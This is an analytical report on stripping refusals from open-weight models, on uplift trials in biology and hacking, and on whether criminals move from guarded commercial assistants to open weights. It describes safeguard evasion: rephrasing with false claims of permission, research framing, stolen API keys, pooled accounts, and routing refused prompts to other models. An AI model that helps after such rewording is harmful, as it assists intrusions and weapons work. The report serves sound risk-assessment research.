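Fame Systems' *Startup Strips Refusal Behavior From AI Models and Profits From It* (2026) describes a company that removes refusal behavior from GLM-5.3, keeps the altered weights private and sells access online, so customers don't have to pay for the removal or the hardware themselves. But they have to send their requests to a provider that could monitor them or close their accounts, so a careful criminal might still prefer a private copy of a weaker model.

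Cost may also matter more when an attacker has to restore missing knowledge. People strip refusals for many reasons, and once someone publishes a stripped model, anyone can use it. Few hobbyists or businesses have any use for a model trained to recover dangerous biology, so fewer people might do the work and publish it. A terrorist group that did it would have good reason to keep the result secret. In such cases the attacker has to fund and do all the work, including finding the data and checking that the model's answers are right.

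To deter an attacker, that price still has to be large compared with the cost of the rest of the plan. Making and spreading a biological weapon takes equipment, materials and skilled people, and a group that can pay for all of these is unlikely to give up over another $10,000. The price would mostly stop people who could not have carried out the attack anyway, unless the model would have made the other steps affordable.

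A short delay can be useful if defenders can use the time to prepare. When Anthropic developed Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model that could build complete cyberattacks, it gave access to selected defenders first. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before attackers had comparable models. Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.3, held back the model's weights for two weeks while vetted security partners helped evaluate its safety.

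Both companies gained that time by withholding the weights. A tamper-resistant safeguard could in principle extend it after release, but a safeguard that takes a lot of computing to remove doesn't guarantee a long delay. Someone with 64 rented chips could get through 2,200 chip-hours in about a day and a half if the work can be divided among machines. A test would need to record how many days a capable team takes to produce a working copy without the safeguard, including time spent on failed attempts, to forecast how much time defenders would have.

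## How much help a model gives once its safeguards are gone

Uplift, U in the formula for added harm, is how much a model stripped of its safeguards improves a user's chance of success. It depends on what information the model contains, whether its answers are right and whether the user can act on them. Most tamper-resistance tests measure only whether the model answers.

### A willing model can still be wrong

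Removing a model's refusals usually leaves it about as capable as before. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026) compared 42 models stripped of refusals with their originals and found that average scores on ability tests changed by between −4.2 and +0.9 percentage points. An attacker can therefore easily stay within a cap on lost ability like TamperBench's, though the modified model keeps the original's mistakes as well as its knowledge.

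Those mistakes can be frequent. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the larger model, without web access, answered 17% of questions correctly and 78% incorrectly on SimpleQA, a set of about 4,000 short factual questions. The questions are hard, and OpenAI's closed o4-mini got 75% wrong, so the problem is not limited to open-weight models.

Removing refusals may also make the mistakes harder to notice. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (2026) compared how Gemma and Qwen models bet on market movements with and without their refusals. The versions without refusals bet on a rise more often, by 12.2 percentage points for Gemma and 7.4 for Qwen, and showed no skill at predicting the market. They also used fewer words expressing uncertainty when they criticized their own answers. Betting on markets is very different from committing crimes, and the finding about uncertainty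 was exploratory, but novices who can't check an answer rely on warnings about uncertainty more than experts do.

### What the usual stand-ins leave out

Measuring uplift directly is slow and expensive, so testers use substitutes. The most common is a compliance score, the share of harmful requests that a model answers. This score depends on how refusals are detected. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* scored about 72,000 responses both by searching for phrases of refusal and with a model trained to recognize refusals, and the two methods disagreed on about a quarter of them. A compliance score also doesn't measure whether the answers are correct.

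Multiple-choice exams such as WMDP test knowledge, but picking the right answer out of four is easier than producing it, and the exam supplies a well-posed question that a novice might never think to ask. OpenAI's biology tests for gpt-oss show how much the format matters. Except in the last row, the scores in the table are for a group of models that included o3 and several versions of gpt-oss.

| Test | Format | Expert score | Models' results |
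|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | Multiple choice | 40% on average | All higher |
| Tacit knowledge (know-how gained from practice) | Multiple choice | 63% for a strong expert, 80% for the experts' most common answers | All above 63%, none above 80% |
| ProtocolQA, finding errors in published lab procedures | Short written answers | 42% for the median expert | All lower |
| TroubleshootingBench, finding errors in unpublished procedures | Short written answers | 36.4% for a strong expert | All lower |
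| Questions on creating a biological threat | Long written answers | About 20% | gpt-oss scored about 0% as released, because it refused, and above 20% after OpenAI's fine-tuning |

The models did better than typical experts when they could choose from a list and worse when they had to find the error themselves. The last row shows the opposite problem, where a model refuses questions it could answer. A test of the released model would have put its knowledge at zero.

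Comparing a model with experts is also an odd way to measure how much it helps novices. A model that answers 30% of the questions correctly does worse than an expert who answers 42%, but it could still greatly help someone who would have answered none. Beating experts does not prove that a model helps novices either. METR (2026), a research organization that evaluates AI models, notes that o3 did better than 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, but that it remained unclear whether a novice could use such a model to do laboratory work.

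### Assuming that the safeguards will fail

In their study of gpt-oss, Wallace and colleagues assumed that someone would remove the model's safeguards. They measured what it could do afterwards rather than how long the safeguards would last.

The researchers first trained gpt-oss to comply with unsafe requests by rewarding it when it did. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and its scores on general tests held up. They then trained it further in each field. For biology, they used web browsing, specialist data, and laboratory procedures into which o3 had inserted errors. They added the procedures because gpt-oss lagged furthest behind experts at finding errors. For hacking, they used 264 "capture the flag" challenges, in which the solver breaks into a deliberately vulnerable program to find hidden text.

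Wallace and colleagues mainly compared gpt-oss with a version of o3 that does not refuse. o3 may have been close to OpenAI's threshold for "High" biological risk, because OpenAI was already treating ChatGPT Agent as High and had released it less than three weeks before gpt-oss. They also compared gpt-oss with the open-weight models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

In biology, the fine-tuned gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on the tacit-knowledge test and scored lower than o3 on OpenAI's other tests. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran four more tests. On these, gpt-oss did about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with web access. On most tests, at least one existing open-weight model came close to gpt-oss even without malicious fine-tuning. Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might slightly increase the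 biological help available from open-weight models.

Most of the improvement in biology came from ending refusals and adding web browsing. OpenAI had also roughly halved some biology-related data in gpt-oss's original training, but this made no visible difference. With its refusals removed, gpt-oss did about as well on biology as o4-mini, which OpenAI had trained without that reduction. The filter in *Deep Ignorance* was much stricter, so the two results don't contradict each other.

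For hacking, by contrast, the extra training raised scores on professional-level challenges only slightly, by less than the margin of error. In simulated networks, where a model has to chain many steps together, neither gpt-oss nor o3 completed a single exercise without hints. Wallace and colleagues attributed most failures to general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or giving up on a promising approach. They estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. An attacker could make that many attempts when searching a private copy of software for flaws, but would risk detection on a live system.

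The original gpt-oss never refused in these hacking tests, so removing its refusals could not have improved its scores. A perfect score on a tamper-resistance test would not have meant the model was any less useful for these tasks, because the test would have measured a safeguard that played no part in the result. The low hacking scores date from August 2025 and don't show how newer open-weight models such as GLM-5.3 would perform.

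### Objections to the gpt-oss study

OpenAI asked outside experts to review its method before the release. One of them, METR (2025), made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI said it had adopted nine. The review covered only changes that OpenAI could make within 14 working days, and METR did not assess whether OpenAI should release the weights.

METR's main remaining concern was that OpenAI had not published the scores at which it would rate a model High. OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds in advance, but it did not share them or explain how it chose them. So outsiders can't tell how close gpt-oss came to High, or whether any plausible result would have stopped the release. The missing thresholds matter because the test results were mixed. o3 had already beaten the expert score on three of four earlier biology tests, so the judgement that o3 was below High depended heavily on ProtocolQA,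 the one it had failed.

METR also noted a route to misuse that the study left out. A biology start-up might retrain gpt-oss extensively for legitimate research and publish the result, which someone else could then misuse. The start-up might have more money and better data than the attacker OpenAI simulated.

Other critics disagree about whether the study overstated or understated the danger of gpt-oss. Some think the model had learned to do well on familiar types of test and made too many mistakes to be much use in practice. Others think the tests could not rule out that it had reached the High level, and that comparing it with rival models distracts from how dangerous it is in absolute terms. Wallace and colleagues partly accept the point about comparisons, warning that a series of releases could reach a dangerous level even if each improves only slightly on the one before.

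### Novices in a laboratory

None of OpenAI's tests involved a person trying to use the model's advice. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomized trial with 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had little or no laboratory experience. Of these, 76 could use the internet but no AI, while the other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off.

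The participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a real laboratory. They worked alone, using a harmless virus, on five tasks that resemble steps in building a virus from its genetic sequence. They received goals but no instructions, and had to pick their own materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the results did not know who had used AI.

The trial's main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed all three, so the trial found no evidence that AI helped.

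The trial by Hong and colleagues is weak evidence that AI did *not* help, because so few people in either group finished. They had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The secondary results mostly favoured the AI group. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without. This difference falls just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. Across four of the tasks, the AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

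Hong and colleagues later added an analysis that combined the evidence from all the tasks. They estimated that, for the three core tasks together, AI multiplied the chance of success by 1.32, with a plausible range of 0.69 to 2.35. Given the 6.6% success rate without AI, U is roughly 2 percentage points, with a plausible range of −2 to +9. This does not measure the uplift for a real attack, because the trial supplied the laboratory and materials and did not require participants to join the steps into one continuous process.

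### Why newer models may help more

One common explanation for the trial's result is that laboratory work depends on manual skills that text can't teach. Both groups of participants rated YouTube as more helpful than any AI model, which partly supports this explanation. Participants who used AI more were also no more likely to succeed at growing cells.

However, the models also gave a lot of bad advice. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans examined the participants' conversations for *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, an analysis by SecureBio and the research organization RAND, and found frequent errors, such as recommending the wrong pieces of DNA. Hong and colleagues had seen the effect in the DNA task, where people with AI requested materials sooner but were no more likely to request the right ones. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 give more accurate advice. Better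 advice would remove one obstacle, but a novice would still have to do the work by hand.

AI helps much more when the whole task can be done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet on eight sets of biology problems. They also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four sets that had expert scores. The models often did better alone than the novices did using them, so the novices were not getting all the help the models could give. A newer model could therefore help novices more by being easier to use, even if it had no more knowledge of biology.

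Participants in these studies did not use open-weight models with their safeguards removed, but Hong and colleagues' results are still relevant to such models. If open-weight models trail closed ones in biology by about as much as AISI found on hacking tasks, then in the first half of 2026 they reached the level of the models Hong and colleagues tested, and the best ones are now beyond it.

### A trial of hacking

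*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes a comparable trial in cybersecurity, which RAND ran for AISI between September 2025 and January 2026. RAND gave half of the 157 participants access to AI and asked everyone to carry out three simulated attacks from start to finish. The differences in completion between the two groups were mostly too small to distinguish from chance, and almost nobody finished the harder attacks with or without AI.

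On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 for people with technical backgrounds. Most of the benefit for novices came in the first few steps, where AI may have taught them the basics or given them the confidence to continue. If this pattern holds, a single uplift figure for a model would be misleading, because the same model would help some types of attacker more than others.

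The trial also gives a rare indication of how much refusals hinder users. Half of the participants with AI met at least one refusal, and 40% of those (about a fifth of all AI users) needed three or more follow-up messages to deal with it. A model without safeguards would have saved them this effort, but no group in the trial used one, so the trial can't show whether more participants would have finished.

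### Answers to would-be terrorists

Tech Against Terrorism's *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026) reports a pilot test of both willingness and uplift. The organization, a London non-profit that counters terrorist activity online, graded nearly 2,500 responses from 27 models to requests based on real terrorist activity. To estimate uplift, the testers used equivalent web searches to gather what a competent person could find in a similar time, then graded how much the model's answer added.

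About a third of the responses gave usable help beyond what a web search would easily find. The models fully refused in 57% of cases. In another 15%, they opened with a refusal but then supplied the content. A keyword search would probably count these responses as safe. Describing the same request as research raised compliance from 17% to 42%.

Two of the 27 were open-weight models that other people had stripped of their safeguards, and they complied with 89% and 100% of requests. These figures measure only compliance, so they don't show how often the answers were better than a web search. In the overall results, 33% of responses gave usable help and 43% were something other than a full refusal, so about three-quarters of the answers that weren't full refusals were useful (33 ÷ 43). As a rough guess, if that proportion held for a stripped model that answers everything, removing refusals would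 more than double the share of useful responses, from 33% to about 77%. This assumes that models' answers would be as useful on subjects they usually refuse to discuss as on other subjects.

Tech Against Terrorism describes its results as a minimum because it sent each request once, only in English, and covered 26 of 151 types of misuse. A persistent user could probably get more out of the same models. But the testers graded the models' text, and nobody tried to use it. The trial by Hong and colleagues shows that people can have capable models for eight weeks and still fail at the task, so the benchmark may overstate what attackers can do with that text even if it understates what models will write.

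### What would turn a tampering score into uplift

The trials described so far compare people who have AI with people who don't. Converting a tampering score into uplift would require a trial that gives several groups the same model with different amounts of its safeguard intact. One group would use the released version, another a fully stripped copy, and others copies with the safeguard partly intact. A further group would have no AI. The difference in results between the groups using the stripped copy and the released version would be the uplift from removing the safeguard, and the groups in between would show how uplift changes with the score.

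There is little reason to expect uplift to rise in proportion to compliance. Suppose a task requires ten answers, and a partly stripped model complies with each request half the time. Someone who asks each question once has about a 0.1% chance of getting all ten answers (0.5¹⁰). Someone who asks each question up to ten times has about a 99% chance, if every attempt is independent. For a patient user with a private copy, this model would be nearly as good as one that never refuses. A second model could have the same 50% compliance score because it always refuses the same five questions and answers the other five. Asking it again would achieve nothing, and the safeguard might stop the user completely.

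Such a trial would have to be very large if it measured only complete success at a difficult task. By a standard calculation, detecting the 1.32-fold improvement that Hong and colleagues estimated, starting from a success rate of 6.6%, would take about 2,500 people in each group. Their trial had about 76 per group. Researchers could use far fewer people by measuring progress through the steps of a task, or by studying fraud and other crimes that need only a computer.

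The results would also go out of date. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* recommends running trials about every six months to check whether benchmarks still reflect what people can do. It also warns that nobody yet knows whether trials overestimate or underestimate AI's effect outside the laboratory. One way to relate trial results to risk is to ask experts, before the results are known, how they would interpret them. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* describes a survey of 30 people with strong forecasting records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists, conducted while the trial by Hong and colleagues was under way. Respondents recorded how different outcomes would change their estimates of biological risk.

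How much an open-weight model without safeguards helps an attacker still depends on what the attacker would otherwise use. Most of these studies compare AI with the internet alone, but a criminal in 2026 can also use a commercial assistant with safeguards. If that assistant is more capable and refuses only some requests, the open-weight model may add much less than those comparisons suggest.

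## Whether attackers leave guarded commercial assistants for open weights

Someone who wants an AI model's help with a crime can usually choose between guarded commercial assistants and open-weight models with their safeguards removed. A safeguard built into a model's weights affects only people who choose that model, so forecasting misuse requires estimating how many will.

Reports from 2026 describe some attackers moving from commercial assistants to open weights, a shift known as migration that many people expect stricter commercial guards to cause. The reports also describe many attackers who stayed with commercial assistants, and several who switched to a less guarded commercial model when a better one refused.

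### Comparing the tools

Attackers care about how capable a model is, whether it will answer their requests, what it costs to set up and who might be watching. Hadley (2026), in *Guardrails Under Test*, notes that the developer of a hosted model can see who is using it and for what, and can restrict or withdraw it. No one can monitor use in this way when a model runs on a private machine.

A rough formula for what a tool is worth to an attacker, for one job, is

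**V = a × p × G − K − b × L**

- **a** is ability: the chance that the job succeeds if the model gives the help requested.
- **p** is the chance that the model gives that help, after any rewording and repeated attempts.
- **G** is what the attacker gains from a success.
- **K** is the cost of setting up the tool, in money and time.
- **b** is the chance that the provider notices and bans the attacker, and **L** is what the attacker loses if that happens.

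An example with invented numbers shows how the considerations trade off, though few criminals would do the calculation. Suppose a hacker gains $2,000 from a successful job. A commercial assistant costs $20 to set up, an open-weight model costs $300, and a ban costs the hacker $500. When the commercial assistant helps, the hacker succeeds on 60% of routine jobs and 40% of difficult ones. With the open-weight model, the rates are 50% and 10%.

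| Invented example | Chance of help | Chance of a ban | Value for a routine job | Value for a difficult job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial assistant, loose guards | 95% | 5% | $1,095 | $715 |
| Commercial assistant, strict guards | 50% | 30% | $430 | $230 |
| Stripped open-weight model | 100% | 0% | $700 | −$100 |

With loose guards, the hacker uses the commercial assistant for everything. With strict guards, the hacker moves the routine job to the open-weight model, where it is worth $700 instead of $430. The hacker still uses the commercial assistant for the difficult job, despite the refusals and the risk of a ban, because the open-weight model is so unlikely to succeed that using it would lose money.

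The hacker could also leave even if the guards stayed the same. If open-weight models improved enough to succeed at the difficult job more than about 27% of the time, they would beat the strictly guarded assistant on that job too.

Instead of downloading open weights, an attacker can try another company's assistant, an older model from the same company with weaker guards, or someone else's account. Many developers of open-weight models also offer them as a hosted service, which saves the attacker from buying hardware but lets the developer read the requests. An attacker who uses DeepSeek's models through DeepSeek's own servers has left the American assistants but has not downloaded any weights, and so cannot tamper with them.

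### How much ability an attacker gives up

AISI estimated that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones at hacking in mid-2026, based on two kinds of test. The first is a set of 70 short tasks, each testing a particular skill. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well on these as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. The second is a long simulated attack. One of these, on a company network, has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older than it and had not been among the best models at hacking.

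AISI treats the long simulations as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. But they are closer to what an unskilled attacker needs, which is a model that can run the whole operation. A skilled hacker who only wants help with particular steps loses less capability by choosing open weights.

A gap measured in months can shrink while the difference in ability grows. If closed models suddenly improve, an open-weight model five months behind may be much worse than the best one available. AISI warned that this might happen, because two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had seen, in April. In July, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) put Kimi K3, a new Chinese model about to become open-weight, significantly below the latest frontier models. (CAISI is the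 US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.)

GLM-5.3 came out in August. Fasano and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, found that it could build complete attacks on its own, as Mythos Preview could in April. The finding doesn't show that the two models are equally capable, and Anthropic competes with GLM-5.3's developer. But Nathan Lambert (2026), who favours open models, reconsiders his earlier optimism in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* and agrees that GLM-5.3 crossed the threshold that had made Mythos alarming. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits before users* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes how researchers at Epoch AI had GLM-5.3 study security fixes for the Firefox browser that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users. The model used these fixes to produce working attacks on six recent releases, with about $1,000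 of computing.

Once an open-weight model is good enough for an attacker's particular job, further improvements in closed models give that attacker no reason to stay with a guarded commercial assistant. Open-weight models have long been good enough for writing fluent phishing emails, but they may not yet be good enough for breaking into a well-defended network.

Open-weight models are also cheaper to use through hosted services. On tasks that both models in a pair always solved, AISI estimated the cost per task at $15.17 for Opus 4.6 against $6.12 for GLM-5.2, and $12.50 for Opus 4.5 against $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. These estimates use the prices that developers advertise for hosted access, so actual costs may differ. An attacker who wants privacy would not get these low prices, because they have to run the model on their own or rented machines, which for the largest models means data-centre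 hardware.

### From forum talk to hacked companies, March to June 2026

Most of the evidence on attackers' choices comes from security companies, which benefit from alarming news about any kind of AI, and from Google and Anthropic, which sell commercial assistants. Their reports contain cases and impressions but very few counts.

One of the few counts available measures how often criminals mention models rather than how often they use them. Transmit Security, a company that sells fraud protection, cites a 2026 report by the security firm CrowdStrike in which criminal forums mentioned ChatGPT 550% more often than any other model. This could reflect ChatGPT's fame as much as criminals' habits, since people use "ChatGPT" loosely for any chatbot. Some of the mentions are also probably complaints.

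Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest January-February 2026* (2026), published in March by another security vendor, reports that criminals of all skill levels on forums were looking into running models themselves, to avoid moderation and bans and to keep their activity private. Few got much out of it. They estimated costs of $5,000 to $50,000 and training times of 3 to 12 months, and complained that the models made things up. One seller of hacking tools, who presumably had more skill than most, called running a model locally "more of a burden than something productive". Forum members aspired to fine-tune models, the attack that most tamper-resistance tests simulate, but did not do it.

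Some of this disappointment was avoidable, because the uncensored models that Check Point Research saw people installing included ones from 2023. But newer evidence also favored commercial models. RAPTOR's developers, who make a legitimate tool for security researchers, found that commercial models reliably wrote attack code that would compile, for about three cents per vulnerability, while models run locally were "often broken". One developer used a commercial coding assistant to build the most impressive malware in the digest, a program of more than 88,000 lines called VoidLink, and had a working version within a week. Check Point Research adds that capable criminals say little on forums, so forum posts mostly describe the less capable ones.

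Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) described the effort some attackers put into keeping access to commercial models. One group with links to China tried a program that signs up for premium accounts and immediately cancels them. Another used software that pools accounts for Gemini, Claude and OpenAI's models, so that losing one hardly matters. In the formula, these tools reduce L, the loss from a ban, and so make a guarded assistant more attractive without weakening its guards. Attackers would not bother with these tools if an open-weight model served them as well.

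In a hacking campaign from the same month, a Chinese-speaking attacker chose differently. The attacker had set up tools for Claude, OpenAI's Codex and several Chinese open-weight models, and had settled on DeepSeek to run attacks automatically. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, saw the attacker's files because the attacker's own AI agent accidentally exposed them online. Unit 42 thinks the Western companies' safeguards "likely" led the attacker to choose DeepSeek. OpenAI confirmed that its safeguards had blocked requests and that it had disabled an account it believes belonged to the attacker.

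The case is weaker evidence that attackers are moving to open weights than it looks. The attacker lived in China, where Anthropic does not offer its models, so DeepSeek was the easier choice. The attacker also used DeepSeek through its developer's servers, where the company could have read everything. The automatic attacks all failed, and the confirmed damage, including data stolen from three organizations, came from work the attacker did by hand.

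In June, the security firm OALABS published an analysis, summarized by Uren (2026) in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, of a hacker who saw no need to switch from commercial assistants to open weights. The hacker, a young man in Addis Ababa with little skill, used Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to break into at least 14 companies. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one violation of its usage policy and Opus 4.5 flagged nine, so fewer than 1% of sessions were flagged. Each time, he rephrased the request and stressed that he had permission to test the company's security, and the model kept helping.

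Uren argues that the same hacker could now do as well with Qwen 3.6 on his own computer. That may be true, but it is a judgement, not a test result. The case also suggests he would have had little reason to try, because his chance of getting help (p) was close to 100% on some of the best models then available. The guards on those models failed because breaking into a company looks the same with or without its permission, so a provider that tightens them will also turn away honest security testers.

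### Reports of a shift from mid-2026

Around the middle of the year, security companies began to describe a shift in preference toward uncensored models. ReliaQuest's *What Threat Actors Are Saying About AI on Dark-Web Forums* reports long threads that rank these models, and members who advise newcomers to use them instead of trying to bypass ChatGPT's safeguards. One member wrote in Russian that GPT models had been unusable for a long time. Forum members accept that models such as Qwen, Dolphin and Mistral are less capable than the best commercial ones, but they value a model that behaves predictably and that no provider can switch off.

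Some members of the same forums sought accounts for commercial models instead. OpenAI and Anthropic run programmes that give vetted security professionals access with looser safeguards, and one member claimed to have paid $500 for such an account. A seller first advertised them at $140, then raised the price to as much as $600, citing high demand. ReliaQuest couldn't verify these offers. If they were genuine, some criminals would pay hundreds of dollars for a commercial model that answers their requests, even though open-weight models with their safeguards removed were free. The worked example would predict this for people with difficult tasks.

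Flashpoint, another security vendor, went further and reported that attackers had moved most of their malicious code generation to private systems in the first half of 2026. But Flashpoint also says defenders cannot see this activity, so it is unclear how it could know that most of the code generation had moved. It also reported that attackers were still developing ways around the limits on commercial models.

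In August, analysts from Google and Accenture told reporters at the Black Hat security conference that threat groups were turning to open-weight models to get around the safeguards on commercial ones. According to Cybersecurity Dive, a trade publication, Google's chief threat analyst, John Hultquist, gave privacy as a motive and asked whether an attacker would want to work "in a place where you could potentially be observed". The article contains no figures or named cases.

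Google's public emphasis therefore changed within three months, from pooled commercial accounts in May to open weights in August. A real shift among attackers is plausible, because GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 came out in between and commercial guards were getting stricter. Both changes would make open weights more attractive. But the May report contained detailed cases and the August remarks did not, so the earlier pattern is better documented.

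### Misuse of Claude

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. They include spying, extortion, propaganda, surveillance and weapons work, and they all used its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic's most capable models, Fable and Mythos, also have its strictest safeguards. The company found only one case of misuse involving either model, and it was distillation, in which a company trains its own model on another model's answers.

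Strict guards may explain this, but so may limited access. The public cannot use Mythos, and Fable became available only partway through the period. The selection of cases may also contribute, because Anthropic chose notable cases rather than a representative sample and could not include misuse it failed to detect.

In two cases, people turned to other models when safeguards blocked their work. A researcher in a country Anthropic doesn't serve spent weeks planning experiments to adapt bird flu to mammals. Safeguards on stronger models blocked such work, so the researcher did all of it on Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, two of Anthropic's weakest models. Anthropic judges that the help was mostly clerical. In the other case, the developers of a platform for virologists set it up to use other companies' more permissive models for prompts that Claude refused. Their software included a test that failed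 if one of these prompts reached Claude. Anthropic does not name the other companies' models, so they could have been open or closed.

Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.3, tried to use Fable for distillation but gave up because of Fable's safeguards. Z.ai employees switched to Opus 4.6 and another American company's best model because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker. Safeguards therefore changed which model they chose, but they wanted a frontier model's answers to train on, which no open-weight model could have supplied, whereas a criminal who only wants to complete a task has more alternatives.

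Two other cases involved models, probably open-weight, that ran on the users' own machines. A military researcher in China used Claude to build software for choosing targets in electronic warfare, and connected it to a model on an internal network. A consultant in Mali used Claude to build a system for the state intelligence service that monitors about 25 million SIM cards. The system uses local models to write files on people from their phone numbers. Anthropic closed the consultant's account, which ended Claude's help but did not affect the finished system.

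In both cases the strong commercial model did the engineering and the local model ran inside the finished product, so neither user had to choose between them. Anthropic does not indicate that anyone had removed the local models' refusals, and summarizing phone records may not trigger refusals anyway.

Other attackers stole access to commercial models, which gave them much of the privacy of a local model without the loss of ability. A French-speaking activist ran a month-long hacking campaign entirely on stolen API keys, the codes that let a customer's software use a model. Members of an extortion group used a victim's key for about three weeks. The victims paid for the computing, and the activity appeared to come from them. Bans were often only a minor nuisance. The operator of the virologists' platform was back within days after Anthropic shut it down. A propagandist in Bangladesh rotated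 through 29 accounts.

It can be unclear which model an attacker is using. Anthropic found sellers of cut-price Claude access who secretly gave their customers a different model. It also accuses two competitors, Moonshot and DeepSeek, of presenting Claude's answers as their own models'. It says Moonshot did this with almost 300,000 requests from users of its open-weight Kimi models in one ten-day period. Transmit Security cites a Google finding that some "malicious" models for sale on criminal forums were commercial models under another name. Attackers' statements about which model they use, which make up much of the forum evidence, are therefore not entirely reliable.

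The newest evidence, from the weeks after GLM-5.3's release, does not settle whether attackers moved to it. In early autumn, more than a month after its weights became public, Lambert wrote that little had visibly changed. After a wave of serious software vulnerabilities came to light in October, he wrote that he still largely held his view but was nervous about it. The number of vulnerabilities alone can't show which models found them, or whether attackers or defenders were using those models.

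### Migration, mixed use and new users

Criminals come to use open-weight models in three ways, which affect total harm differently, although people often call all of them migration. Some abandon a commercial assistant, some add an open-weight model to the commercial ones they already use, and others never had a commercial assistant. The table gives an invented example with 100 people in each situation. Suppose 10% succeed at a crime without AI, 30% with a guarded assistant, 25% with an open-weight model and 40% with both.

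| Invented example | Successes before | Successes after | Successes that involve the open-weight model | Change in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 people leave a guarded assistant | 30 | 25 | 25 | −5 |
| 100 people add an open-weight model | 30 | 40 | 40 | +10 |
| 100 people start using AI | 10 | 25 | 25 | +15 |

An investigator would count 25 crimes each involving the open-weight model for the people who left a commercial assistant and the people who were new to AI. The model added 15 crimes among the newcomers, but switching to it slightly reduced crime among the former assistant users because it was a worse tool than the assistant.

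Mixed use is the best documented of the three. The military researcher in China, the platform for virologists and Unit 42's hacker all used several models at once. A Chinese company that ran more than 20 deceptive dating apps used Claude to play thousands of invented people, a smaller model from another developer to suggest replies for its human workers, and a third model to make pictures. Full migration is harder to document, because someone who has left a provider no longer appears in its records. The closest evidence comes from ReliaQuest's study, in which forum members advise others to give up on GPT models.

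New users are even harder to find, though the case in Mali may include some. The consultant had a Claude subscription, but the intelligence officers who request files on phone numbers need only the local system and may never have had an account with any AI company. Open weights could also matter more for people in countries that American providers don't serve, although Anthropic's cases include many users in China, Russia and Iran who got access anyway.

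### When criminals lose a tool

Criminologists call it "displacement" when crime blocked in one place moves to another. None of the reports on AI measures how many blocked users move to open weights, give up, or find another way back to the same assistant. The malware market, which Uren also discusses, offers a useful comparison. Since 2024, an international police effort called Operation Endgame has been shutting down services that criminals use to infect computers.

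Many criminals, but not all, moved when police disrupted the services they used. After police disrupted other programs for stealing passwords, customers switched to Rhadamanthys, which grew until police shut it down too in November 2025. Several services also came back, one within about three months and another within six. But the security company Proofpoint found that moving took time and effort, because criminals had to rebuild their methods around each new program, and that the raids made them trust one another less.

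Changing AI models is usually easier than changing malware, since many tools let the user select a different model in the settings. Police also can't shut down an open-weight model the way they shut down Rhadamanthys. Both differences suggest that blocked attackers could switch models more often than they switch malware services, though nobody has measured this.

Even complete displacement need not cancel the benefit of commercial guards. ReliaQuest argues that guards are worth having if they push attackers onto less capable models. If a share d of the blocked users moves to a model that is e times as effective for them as the old one, and the rest give up, successful crimes among these users fall by

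**1 − d × e**

If half of the attackers move and the new model is three-quarters as effective (e = 0.75), successful crimes fall by 62.5%. If all of them move, successful crimes fall by 25%. The benefit disappears only if everyone moves and the new model is just as effective. The shrinking gap that AISI measured pushes e towards 1, at least for the attacks that open-weight models can already handle.

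### What a forecast has to assume about other models

The developer of an open-weight model faces the same problem, because attackers may respond to a safeguard by switching to other tools. In the worked example, suppose the developer adds a tamper-resistant safeguard, and the model now helps the hacker with the routine job only half the time. The model's value to the hacker falls from $700 to $200. Whether the hacker switches depends on the other tools available.

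| Other tools available | Hacker's choice without the safeguard | Hacker's choice with it | Chance that the crime succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial assistant with loose guards | Commercial assistant | Commercial assistant | 57% before and after |
| Commercial assistant with strict guards | The open-weight model | Commercial assistant | Falls from 50% to 30% |
| The same, plus an equally good stripped model | Either open-weight model | The other open-weight model | 50% before and after |

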